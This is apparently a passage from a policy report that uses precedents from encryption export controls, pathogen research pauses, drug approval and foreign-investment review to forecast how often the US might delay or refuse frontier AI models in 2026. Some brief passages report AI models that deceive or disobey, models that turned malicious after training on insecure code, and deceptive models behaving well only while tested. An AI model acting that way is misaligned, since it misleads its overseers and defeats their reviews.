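Forecasters usually learn a regulator's standards by comparing what it approves with what it refuses, which is very hard when the reasons are classified. Suppose BIS stops a company from exporting a machine because of intelligence about the buyer. Outsiders see only the refusal, if they hear of it, and may conclude that BIS objects to the machine. If another company then got a licence for an identical machine, the two decisions would look inconsistent.

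Much of the unclassified record is also withheld from the public. CFIUS must keep filings confidential, including the fact that a company has filed. A 2025 law requires BIS to send Congress a report detailing individual licence decisions on certain organisations in China and other arms-embargoed countries, but exempts the report from public disclosure, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

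Courts can scrutinize only part of the process. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. Two years later an appeals court ruled that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. That right did not extend to classified evidence, and the law bars courts from reviewing the president's judgment of the security risk.

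Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a security decision from a political one. In the US Steel case, the election and the union's opposition were probably more useful to a forecaster than anything officials disclosed about the security risk. Forecasters have to rely on overall rates and visible changes in policy, and should be less confident about any single case. They don't yet have useful overall rates for AI, and the test for which models are covered is classified.

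### Encryption software in the 1990s

The nearest precedent for licensing an AI model is the US government's attempt to control encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s officials classed strong encryption software as a munition. Anyone who wanted to send it abroad, or post it online where foreigners could download it, needed a State Department licence. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, advised on these decisions.

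Officials readily allowed mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, but generally refused stronger products except for uses such as banking. Netscape therefore offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and most foreigners a 40-bit version. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the 40-bit version was much weaker. In 1995 a French researcher broke it in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Many companies weakened their products instead of applying for licences they didn't expect to get, so a count of refusals would miss much of the effect of the controls.

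The controls were also hard to apply consistently to code. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a book containing encryption code but classed a disk with the same code as a munition.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and officials replied that he needed a licence. He asked again in 1993, listing five items separately, including his academic paper. Officials classed all five as munitions and did not say he was free to publish the paper until 1995, after he had sued.

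In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. By the time the case reached an appeals court, the Commerce Department had taken over the licensing of commercial encryption. In May 1999 a panel of appeals judges ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion. It also found that the 90-day limit on decisions meant little, because officials could refer a case to the president, who had no deadline. Today's export rules also allow cases to be referred to the president with no deadline.

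The ruling never became binding precedent. The court withdrew it that September so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. The case ended in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work.

The government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. From the end of 1996, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover the keys. In 1998 officials dropped that condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 they allowed most exports of retail products of any strength after a one-time technical review, and let people publish source code online if they notified the government.

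Bernstein's lawsuit was one of several pressures on the controls. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption, American companies were losing business, and Congress was considering bills to end the controls. In 1998 campaigners also built a machine that broke a 56-bit key in under three days, so the permitted strength no longer offered much protection.

Critics of the June 2026 directive made a similar argument about foreign availability, pointing out that other models had the same abilities as Fable 5. But a government can control a hosted AI model much more easily than encryption software. Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 for everyone within hours, while people could copy an encryption program from a book. Models that anyone can download are more like encryption software, since a government cannot recall the copies with a later order.

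The government never fully abolished the encryption controls. According to Export Law Blog, BIS denied 321 of about 31,000 export applications of all kinds in 2014, and encryption software was the second most frequently denied item, after rifle scopes.

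## Experiments on dangerous pathogens

The US government's special review of experiments that could make dangerous viruses worse considered only three projects in its first five years, while export officials decide tens of thousands of applications a year. Scientists disagreed about which projects the review should cover. American review of frontier AI models is at a similar stage, with few cases and no settled standard.

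Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is harmless, but some studies change a pathogen in ways that could help it spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters say this work helps scientists design vaccines and predict how viruses will evolve. Opponents fear that an altered pathogen could escape from a laboratory. The government controls this research mainly through grants and contracts, so a refused project gets no federal money but could often continue with private funds.

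### The 2014 funding pause

On 17 October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. A series of safety incidents at government laboratories had led officials to reconsider the risks, according to *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

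Agencies gave no new money for experiments of this kind. According to HHS, the health department that includes NIH, they also stopped contract work already under way and asked scientists with grants to pause voluntarily. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed.

The pause stopped 21 projects. NIH could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security, and it granted the first exemptions within about two months. It eventually exempted 10 projects, five on influenza and five on MERS. The other 11 (52%) had no exemption.

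Officials expected to finish assessing the risks and adopt a new policy in 2015, according to BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014). But the pause had no fixed end date, and the Congressional Research Service noted that it would last until the government adopted that policy. The government's biosecurity advisers made their recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after 38 months and almost two years later than expected.

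Officials spent most of that time deciding how to review such projects, so even an excellent proposal could do little to shorten the wait.

### The review that replaced it

When the pause ended, HHS began to review, case by case, research that could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a pathogen likely to be both highly contagious and highly dangerous to people, which scientists had made more contagious or more dangerous. Disease surveillance and vaccine development were largely exempt.

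A proposal first had to pass the funding agency's ordinary scientific review. If the agency wanted to fund it and thought it met the definition, the agency referred it to a group of experts from across HHS. The group considered whether the likely benefits justified the risks, whether researchers could answer the same question with a safer method, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. It then advised the agency, which could fund the project, attach conditions or refuse.

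By early 2023 the group had reviewed three projects, all on influenza, and rejected none. NIH funded two of them and, in place of the third, supported alternative experiments that did not need the same kind of enhanced virus.

HHS did not announce the first two approvals, which became public through press reports in February 2019. One was for a University of Wisconsin project that had been on hold since 2014, a delay of more than four years, although no reviewer ever formally refused it.

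Three cases without a refusal are weak evidence that refusals are rare. If the group refused 50% of projects, it would approve three in a row one time in eight, and if it refused 60%, about 6% of the time. The group is unlikely to refuse nearly everything, but the record is compatible with any refusal rate from zero to about half.

Because there were only three projects, counting the change to the third as an adverse first decision would raise the rate of such decisions from zero to 33%. The projects were also a selected group, since the funding agency already wanted to support them.

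### The dispute over referrals

Critics said that funding agencies sent too few projects to the review. The agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to refer it, which gave it a reason to interpret the definition narrowly. One of them, Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, argued that NIH had largely bypassed the review by not referring projects that should have been reviewed.

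The best-known dispute was over a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, for research on bat coronaviruses, some of it at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH did not refer the project for review. In October 2021 it told Congress that its staff had examined the plans in advance and found they did not meet the definition, because nobody had shown that the bat viruses infected people. NIH officials also responded to broader criticism by saying that the review was meant for a small subset of gain-of-function research.

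The low number of referrals could mean that agencies applied a narrow definition faithfully or that they were avoiding scrutiny. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that HHS had not explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so funders could interpret it differently. Early that year, the government's biosecurity advisers concluded that the definition was too narrow and recommended extending the review to some less contagious or less deadly pathogens.

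This dispute also affects the refusal rate. If funding agencies had referred another ten borderline projects and the group had refused five, it would have refused five of 13, or 38%, without becoming any stricter.

The same problem could arise with AI. If few models pass the NSA's classified threshold, officials could clear them all, and outsiders would still not know how officials would treat a model just below it.

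### The 2025 order and the second pause

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that would have sent more studies to special review, but it was narrower than a 2023 proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

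The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with "insufficient levels of oversight". It also suspended federal funding for such research until a new policy was in place.

NIH identified 40 projects that summer and kept adding others. On 25 November it gave Christopher Brooke, a virologist at the University of Illinois, 48 hours to stop work on a project, according to The Daily Illini's *UI researcher loses grant funding amid NIH shakeup* (2026). HHS had not previously considered the project's viruses dangerous enough to regulate strictly.

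The full number of suspended awards is uncertain. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis, found that NIH had suspended at least 22 awards for tuberculosis research alone, more than the press had reported. It also described a letter from NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, that listed another 172 awards for possible suspension. The known total is therefore at least 41, and could be above 200 if NIH suspended most of the awards on Memoli's list.

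The number of tuberculosis projects surprised many scientists, because the debate had mostly been about viruses that could cause a pandemic. In July 2025, the American Society for Microbiology complained that NIH had stopped experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years. It also cited reports that agencies and their staff disagreed about what the order meant. When the scope of a pause is unclear, whether a project is stopped can depend on which official reviews it.

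### The policy in late 2026

The replacement policy was due by early September 2025, but the government issued it on 20 July 2026, 321 days late. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) divides this research into two classes. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven listed outcomes, if it could seriously harm society. An agency can fund a project that merely has the potential to produce one of those outcomes, but only after a new review body has checked that it does not belong in the banned class.

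The new body's approval rate won't be directly comparable with the 2017 review's. The earlier group could approve work on an enhanced pathogen if the benefits justified the risks, whereas the new body has to make sure a project will not cross into banned research. The new body could therefore approve nearly every project it sees while the government refuses to fund the whole banned class.

The policy also addresses the old complaint about referrals. Every applicant for federal life-science funding must state in writing whether the project falls into either class, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. The review body must also publish an annual report on its recommendations, which should let outsiders calculate an approval rate more easily than before.

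A researcher who fails to recognise or report banned work can lose existing federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. This penalty will probably lead some scientists to refer more projects and others to abandon borderline ideas before applying, and the approval rate will not include those abandoned ideas.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who welcomed the 2014 pause, said the new policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology argued that the banned categories were so broad they would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

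Much depends on how agencies carry out the policy, for which it sets these deadlines.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Agencies set up the review body | 18 October 2026 |
| Agencies issue guidance to research institutions | 17 November 2026 |
| Institutions set up their own review panels | 16 January 2027 |
| The review body makes a recommendation on a project | Within 90 days of receiving the file, where practicable |

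NIH will lift the suspension only when agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In mid-November, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes for its researchers, still described the flagged projects as paused. By then the suspension had lasted 18 months.

Even if everyone meets these deadlines, some scientists could wait much longer. An institution must set up its own panel before sending a borderline project to a funding agency. If it sets one up on the last permitted day and immediately submits a complete file, the review body might not answer until mid-April 2027, more than 23 months after Trump's order.

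### The chance of a general pause

A pause on this research was in force for about 56 of the 145 months from October 2014 to mid-November 2026, or 39% of the time. That figure is too high as a general estimate because the count begins on the day the first pause started. Counting from January 2010 gives 28%. Both figures are based on just two pauses, which covered different research, so they support only a very rough forecast.

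The 2017 review is still a useful comparison because its decisions did not show the larger risk to scientists, which was a pause on the whole class of research. Chinese game publishers faced the same kind of risk during the two licence freezes. The review's decisions included no refusals, so a scientist who looked only at them could easily have concluded that there was little risk of being stopped.

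If American officials paused all "Mythos-like" AI models after a serious incident, the release of a well-protected model could depend on how quickly the government wrote new rules. In both pathogen pauses, the new rules came much later than officials had planned.

Some projects can go ahead before a pause ends. NIH exempted almost half of the affected projects from the 2014 pause. An AI developer whose model had a clear defensive use might likewise get permission for limited access well before a pause ended, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5 during its suspension.

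## What the cases share and where they differ

Regulators in most of these fields seldom refuse a product permanently, but they often send it back, attach conditions or take a long time to decide. The table gives the figures for each case, and a dash marks a gap in the public record. It leaves out Britain and the European Union, where AI developers do not have to wait for a government decision before launching a model.

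| Case | Adverse first decisions | Lasting refusals | Withdrawals | Typical delay or review time | Legal deadline | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US frontier models, June to early December 2026 | 1 of 8 releases known, plus 1 suspension | None known | None known | Restrictions of 13–18 days | None | No public rule |
| Chinese AI services | – | – | – | 2 months on average in Beijing | None | Developer: the service passes published tests |
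| New US medicines | 50% in 2000–2012; at most about a third in 2025 | Up to 26.5% in 2000–2012 | About 2% | Median of 435 days from first refusal to approval | 8 or 12 months (a target) | Company: the drug is safe, effective and well made |
| US reactors, applications of 2007–2009 | 0 or 1 of 18 | 0 or 1 of 18 | 8 of 18 | Median review of 101 months | 18 months, under a 2025 order | Company: the reactor is safe |
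| US aircraft designs | – | – | – | At least six years for Boeing's three newest jets | None | Manufacturer: the design meets each rule |
| US launch and re-entry licences, 2021 to June 2025 | 1 of 8 projects | 0 of 8 | – | Average review of 93 days in the latest figures | 180 days | Company: the flight does not endanger the public |
| US exports, fiscal 2023 | 2–15% | – | – | Average review of 38 days, rising to 62 in 2025 | 90 days, unless the case reaches the president | Agencies weigh the item, buyer and use |
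| Foreign takeovers of US companies, 2025 | – | 9 of about 170 deals, including 7 abandoned | 61 of 207 notices, 51 of them refiled | – | 105 days, then 15 for the president | Government: the deal threatens security |
| US pathogen experiments, 2017 to early 2023 | 0 or 1 of 3 | 0 or 1 of 3 | – | General pauses of 38 months and at least 18 | None then; 90 days "where practicable" since 2026 | Reviewers judge whether benefits justify risks |

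The delay column uses different measures because no single measure exists for every field, so an average across its rows would not be meaningful. The figure for medicines starts at the first refusal, those for reactors and licences cover the whole review, and those for pathogens describe pauses that stopped many projects at once.

Medicines have by far the highest rate of lasting refusals, mainly because the FDA requires proof that a drug works. Of the 302 drugs in the 2000–2012 study, 80 (26.5%) had not won approval by the end, and 61 of those had problems with efficacy. The other 19, or 6% of all the drugs, stayed off the market over safety, manufacturing or labelling alone. Including the 28 of the 61 that also had safety problems raises the share to 16%. American officials have not asked AI developers to prove that their models are useful, so 6–16% is a better starting point than 26.5%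 for estimating the rate of lasting refusals.

### Why officials rarely refuse for good

Developers drop many weak products before officials see them. Carpenter and Ting had reliable records for 16,723 drugs that companies had tested on people over about 30 years. The companies submitted only 2,789 of them, or one in six, to the FDA. They abandoned the others or left them unresolved.

AI developers also screen their own models, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But companies can screen for a regulator's objections only if they know roughly what those will be. Chinese developers know the pass marks. American developers have to guess, and after the June disputes the Cato Institute complained that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". Officials will therefore probably object to American developers' models more often than drug regulators would object to drugs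 from equally skilled and cautious companies.

Companies also fix refused products and try again. The FDA eventually approved 82% of the refused drugs that companies resubmitted, most often when the problem was in the factory or the label. Weak safeguards on an AI model are a similar problem, because a developer can change them in days or weeks without retraining the model. Anthropic took less than three weeks to add a new filter to Fable 5 and get the controls lifted. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the requests that the filter blocks, according to The Free Press Journal.

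A fault in the model itself takes longer to fix, though still not long compared with medicine. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the news that it had scrapped the model's predecessor. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a proposal for new laws, would let a government agency ban a developer from releasing further models, but only until the developer had corrected the violation.

Regulators often approve something with conditions instead of refusing it. In 2025 the committee that reviews foreign takeovers cleared 15 notices with conditions, while the president ordered only two buyers to sell. Conditions suit AI models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can choose who gets access and what they can do. The government set conditions for both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. Conditions would not work for a model that people can download, since the developer loses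 control of each copy.

### Deadlines and silence

Regulators tend to make decisions close to their deadlines, as the FDA's record shows, but American AI reviews have no such deadline. What happens when officials miss a deadline matters more than the deadline itself. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could sell its medicine if the FDA did not block it in time, whereas today the company must wait for approval.

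OpenAI proposed something close to the 1938 rule in June 2026. Its plan would require CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models before release, but developers could release them without penalty if CAISI did not finish in time. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that this requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of allowing automatic release.

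Under the current American rules, a developer may formally release a model if it hears nothing from the government, but OpenAI waited for officials before launching GPT-5.6. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, the commerce secretary wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A developer that hears nothing might therefore reasonably decide to wait.

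Long waits are especially harmful in AI because developers replace their models so quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only 84 days after Fable 5. A 13-day delay would take up about 15% of that period, and a 90-day delay would outlast it. The 435 days that a typical refused drug waits for approval would outlast several models. A delay of three or four months can therefore amount to a lasting refusal for a particular model, even if officials never formally refuse it. The developer loses less than a drug company would, because it can carry much of what it has learned into the next version.

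### Approval as a decision to stop waiting

Daniel Carpenter's theory in *Protection without Capture* (2004) explains why a regulator may delay a product that already looks acceptable. It treats approval as a decision to stop waiting for more evidence. The regulator updates its estimate of the product's danger as test results come in. Waiting improves the estimate but frustrates the company and everyone who wants the product.

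In the model, the harm seen after testing for a time *t* is *X*(*t*) = *μt* + *σz*(*t*), where *μ* is the product's true harm per period, *σ* measures how noisy the tests are, and *z*(*t*) is a random term that averages zero. The regulator gains a one-off benefit *A* from approving the product and then suffers the harm *μ* in every later period. If it discounts the future at a rate *δ* and knows *μ* for certain, it should approve whenever *μ* is below *δA*.

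Suppose the regulator values approval at 100 and discounts the future at 10% a year. It would approve any product it knew would do less than 10 a year in harm, measured on the same scale. If it estimates the harm at 9 but is very uncertain, it may still wait, because another test could show that the true figure is 12. As evidence accumulates, each new test changes the estimate less, and the estimated harm the regulator will accept rises towards 10.

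The regulator in Carpenter's model waits because it can't undo an approval, not because it is especially averse to risk. A real regulator could recall a harmful product, but Carpenter assumes that a recall would not restore its reputation, since the public would already have concluded that it made a bad decision. The FDA had good reason to value its reputation for good decisions. It had not approved thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, and this helped it win wider powers in 1962.

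The public notices harm from a bad approval more easily than harm from a slow one, because patients who die waiting for a drug rarely know that it might have saved them. The maker of the painkiller Vioxx withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA scientist estimated that the drug had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths. Critics have blamed the late approval of a heart drug for more than 10,000 American deaths a year, but Carpenter and Ting call that estimate plausible but not rigorous.

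In Carpenter's model, very quick approvals are rare, and some products never win approval although the regulator never formally refuses them. The model also predicts that frequent applicants get faster decisions, even if their safety record is somewhat worse than average, because the regulator knows them better. This would favour the few large AI developers that deal with officials all the time. But familiarity with officials did not protect Anthropic in June, when they suspended an AI model they had helped to test.

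Other parts of the theory fit AI less well. Officials can have a hosted model switched off within hours, an option that Carpenter's regulator doesn't have. They may therefore let more models launch and suspend some later, so a forecast for AI should give more weight to suspensions than one based on medicines.

By contrast, nobody can recall the copies of a downloadable model. Khan adds that when people run a model themselves, its developer can't observe how they misuse it. Waiting for more evidence before release is most valuable for these models, but the American framework reportedly does not cover them.

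Carpenter also assumes that a product's danger is unrelated to how well it works. For AI models with strong hacking skills, the two are closely linked, because the same skill helps both defenders and attackers find flaws. The models that users want most may therefore face the hardest reviews.

Foreign competition pushes officials towards earlier approval, and it was one reason Trump rejected the first draft of the June order. A slow drug regulator can also lose its country business, but a late medicine mostly affects people with one disease. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that a late general-purpose model could hold back the whole economy. The loss depends on how much better the new model is than those already available, which the paper does not establish.

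The biggest difficulty is measurement, because delaying a release helps only if the tests measure the danger. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure two of the main risks, which are losing control of an AI system and AI speeding up its own development. In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale even for jailbreaks.

Officials may still withhold approval when the available tests are poor. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi 2020) models a regulator that expects others to judge its decision later, when they know more than it did. Such a regulator may limit or delay a product even when it expects no new information. If officials think this way about AI, a review could continue long after useful testing has ended.

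### When a company chooses to apply

Carpenter's theory takes the flow of applications as given. His later model with Ting adds the company's choice of when to apply, and a numerical example shows how strongly that choice can affect the refusal rate.

Suppose one product in five is strong and the rest are weak. Only the company knows which kind it has, and it can run up to two public tests before applying. On a scale from 0 to 1, strong products have an expected quality of 0.30 and weak ones 0.20, and the regulator wants at least 0.32.

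One successful test raises the estimate for a strong product to about 0.36 and for a weak one to about 0.27. The regulator wants to approve only the strong ones but can't tell them apart. If every company applied after one success, the average quality would be just under 0.30, which is too low to approve. So the regulator refuses some of these early applications, just often enough that a company with a weak product gains nothing by applying at once instead of testing again.

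The table shows what happens when applying becomes more expensive. Costs are on the same scale as quality, and each test costs 0.002. The results come from applying Carpenter and Ting's formulas to the invented values.

| | Applying costs 0.10 | Applying costs 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong products among early applications | 52% | 52% |
| Early applications refused | 41% | 14% |
| Early applications that are weak but approved | 28% | 41% |

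The regulator's standard and the quality of the applications stay the same, but the refusal rate falls by about two-thirds because the higher cost already discourages companies with weak products. The regulator also approves more weak products as a result. A second outcome is possible with these values, in which every company waits for another test instead of applying early.

Carpenter and Ting's main prediction is that mistaken approvals after short testing will more often go to companies that can test cheaply, which are usually large, while those after long testing will more often go to companies for which tests are expensive. They found consistent support for this in the FDA's record.

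Giving officials access to a finished model costs a large AI developer little compared with training it. If the delay is also short, the theoretical model implies that officials would need to refuse more often to discourage weak submissions. AI testing is shorter than medical testing, and large companies do most of it, so mistaken approvals would also be most likely for their models. Both conclusions assume that officials can refuse and that developers can predict how often they will, neither of which is clear in the United States.

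### How far the comparison with medicines goes

Supporters of an "FDA for AI" stress that required approval changes a company's incentives. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies take the rules seriously because they can't sell anything without approval, while large technology companies can treat fines as a running cost. The approval requirement also gave drug companies a reason to find out how their products worked. AI developers already test their models heavily, but required approval could push them to produce evidence that others can check.

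In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier AI badly. They say the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the possible harms, those harms may spread beyond the original user, and many different actors build, adapt and deploy a single system.

Carpenter and Ezell did not reject approval for AI altogether. They thought governments could overcome some of these problems by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and developing better tests. Later events have addressed parts of their argument.

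Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but officials restored them on different dates and to different users. They were in effect judging a combination of model, safeguards and customers. Anthropic's framework similarly requires a new safety report when a model is materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones, or when a comparable model has materially weaker safeguards. It does not specify how large a change is material, so a developer and a regulator could still disagree about whether an update needs a new review.

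The government now has a classified test of hacking ability, but there is still no accepted measure for loss of control. Forecasts of the hacking risk can therefore be somewhat more reliable than forecasts of the other uncertain harms.

The other two objections remain largely unanswered. Dangerous abilities can still spread through copied models. Anthropic's proposed duties apply only to developers that train very large models and have either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, so they would not cover a smaller company that adapted a powerful model for a risky use.

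*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* points out that drug trials look for harm to the people who take a drug and do not test whether someone could use it against others. Officials who review an AI model's hacking skills are mostly worried about that kind of misuse. Export licensing is a closer match in this respect, because it also considers who will use a product and against whom.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) borrow certification from aircraft regulation, staged development from drug regulation and accident prevention from nuclear regulation. They think such a system could survive a court challenge if Congress created it, but warn that the normal federal rulemaking process may be too slow for AI.

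The Cato Institute opposes an FDA for AI but considers the informal American process worse in some ways. The FDA has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks, and companies have a set procedure to follow. Past approval rates are also a better guide to future decisions at the FDA, because its process stays broadly the same from one application to the next, while a new president, a new official or a single phone call can change the informal AI process.

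In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei favors regulating AI like aircraft for now, with required tests and government power to block or reverse a release. But he expects that the most powerful systems may eventually be more like weapons-usable nuclear material. Governments would then have reason to control who may build or hold them, and the approval rates of agencies that mostly help companies fix their products would be a poor guide to how often governments would refuse permission.

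## When a government might refuse a frontier model

Whether an official objection leads to a short delay or a lasting refusal depends mostly on how easily the developer can fix the problem. The table lists seven plausible grounds for objection. Its repair times are rough estimates, and only those for safeguards and deception draw on actual AI cases.

| Ground | What reviewers would see | Time to fix | Most likely result |
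|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Scores on tests of hacking or weapons skills | Hard to fix without weakening the model | Conditions |
| Failed safeguards | Jailbreaks found by testers or outsiders | Days to weeks | Delay |
| Weak protection against theft | Security audits, simulated attacks, past breaches | Days to months | Delay or conditions |
| Deception or disobedience | Alignment tests, records of incidents | Weeks to months, with retraining | Long delay, or refusal of that version |
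| Plan to let anyone download the model | The developer's release plan | None, if the developer hosts the model instead | Lasting refusal of the downloadable version |
| Foreign owners or users | Ownership records, customer lists, intelligence | Days to weeks for users, months for owners | Conditions |
| Conflict with the government | Possibly nothing about the model | No technical fix | Delay or harsher conditions |

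### Abilities and safeguards

A developer can't easily remove a dangerous ability, but it can limit who uses the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had advised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, against even a staggered launch until other agencies signed off. The public still got the model 13 days after the limited release began.

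Developers may not know in advance whether their model passes the threshold for this objection, because the NSA's criteria are classified, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The objection weakens as rival models catch up. A lasting refusal based on a model's abilities alone is more plausible for biological weapons than for hacking. Amodei argues that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders.

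Failed safeguards are usually the easiest problem to fix, as Anthropic showed with Fable 5. But when Lutnick lifted the controls, he reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). In his letter, he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. A developer can therefore fix one fault and still face a second suspension over another. If officials demanded perfect safeguards, they would be refusing clearance indefinitely, since British testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they attacked.

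### Theft, deception and downloadable models

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the developer's safeguards. The framework that accompanied Amodei's essay would require developers to guard against theft by outsiders and their own staff, and to share details with a government agency on request. A company can restrict staff access in days, but may need months to rebuild the systems where it trains and stores its models.

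Blocking a release would not prevent theft, because the weights are already on the developer's computers. An official worried about theft would have more reason to demand better security as a condition of release, or to step in before training.

Deception and disobedience are harder to fix because the developer may have to retrain the model. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over such faults and released its successor 50 days after news of the cancellation. Retraining can also create new problems. Mark and Scher cite research in which training models to write insecure code sometimes made them malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. Reviewers would also have weaker evidence, since a deceptive model might behave well during a test.

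An official with clear evidence that a model is deceptive would have good reason to refuse that version, though the developer could submit a retrained one. The American framework reportedly tests hacking ability, so officials might learn about deception mainly from the developer or after an incident.

A government has the strongest case for a lasting refusal when a dangerous model would be released for anyone to download, because nobody could recall the copies. The developer could still offer the model through its own servers, so the refusal need only cover the downloadable version.

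American officials have shown little sign of acting against such models, which their framework reportedly does not cover. The Trump administration also adopted a policy of not enforcing a January 2025 rule that extended export controls to model weights, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

### Foreign users and owners

HSF Kramer reports that since the June suspension, Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If it collects this data, it might be able to obey a similar order without cutting off Americans.

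Such an order could still cut off close allies. The June directive ended the UK AI Security Institute's access to the models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Trump also refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

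Foreign ownership, which kept Calvert Cliffs 3 from getting a reactor licence, takes longer to change. A foreign-owned AI developer might still win approval by signing a security agreement, like Nippon Steel's, that puts Americans in charge of the developer's models and data.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A developer in conflict with the government may face objections that no technical change can resolve. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. No American company had received that label before. Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

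Anthropic sued in California and Washington. The California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the label and Trump's order on 26 March, Fortune (2026) reported. In August she ruled the Pentagon's measures illegal, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She wrote that an "empty invocation of national security" did not entitle the government to punish its critics, according to Engadget's *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'*.

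Federal agencies had kept using Claude, including in the war with Iran. Lin found that this undercut the claim that Anthropic was a security risk, TechSpot reported. According to MeriTalk, the government won part of the case because the record did not show that some agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, had taken final action against the company.

In the Washington case, however, an appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

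The designation concerns government purchasing and is not a refusal of clearance, but it may have affected how officials treated Fable 5. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, since it was unclear why officials had singled out the company's models.

A senior White House official gave a different account, calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP. Officials also restricted GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had no similar dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's dispute may have made the action against it harsher, but officials would probably have worried about a model like Fable 5 whoever made it.

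### What export-control law permits

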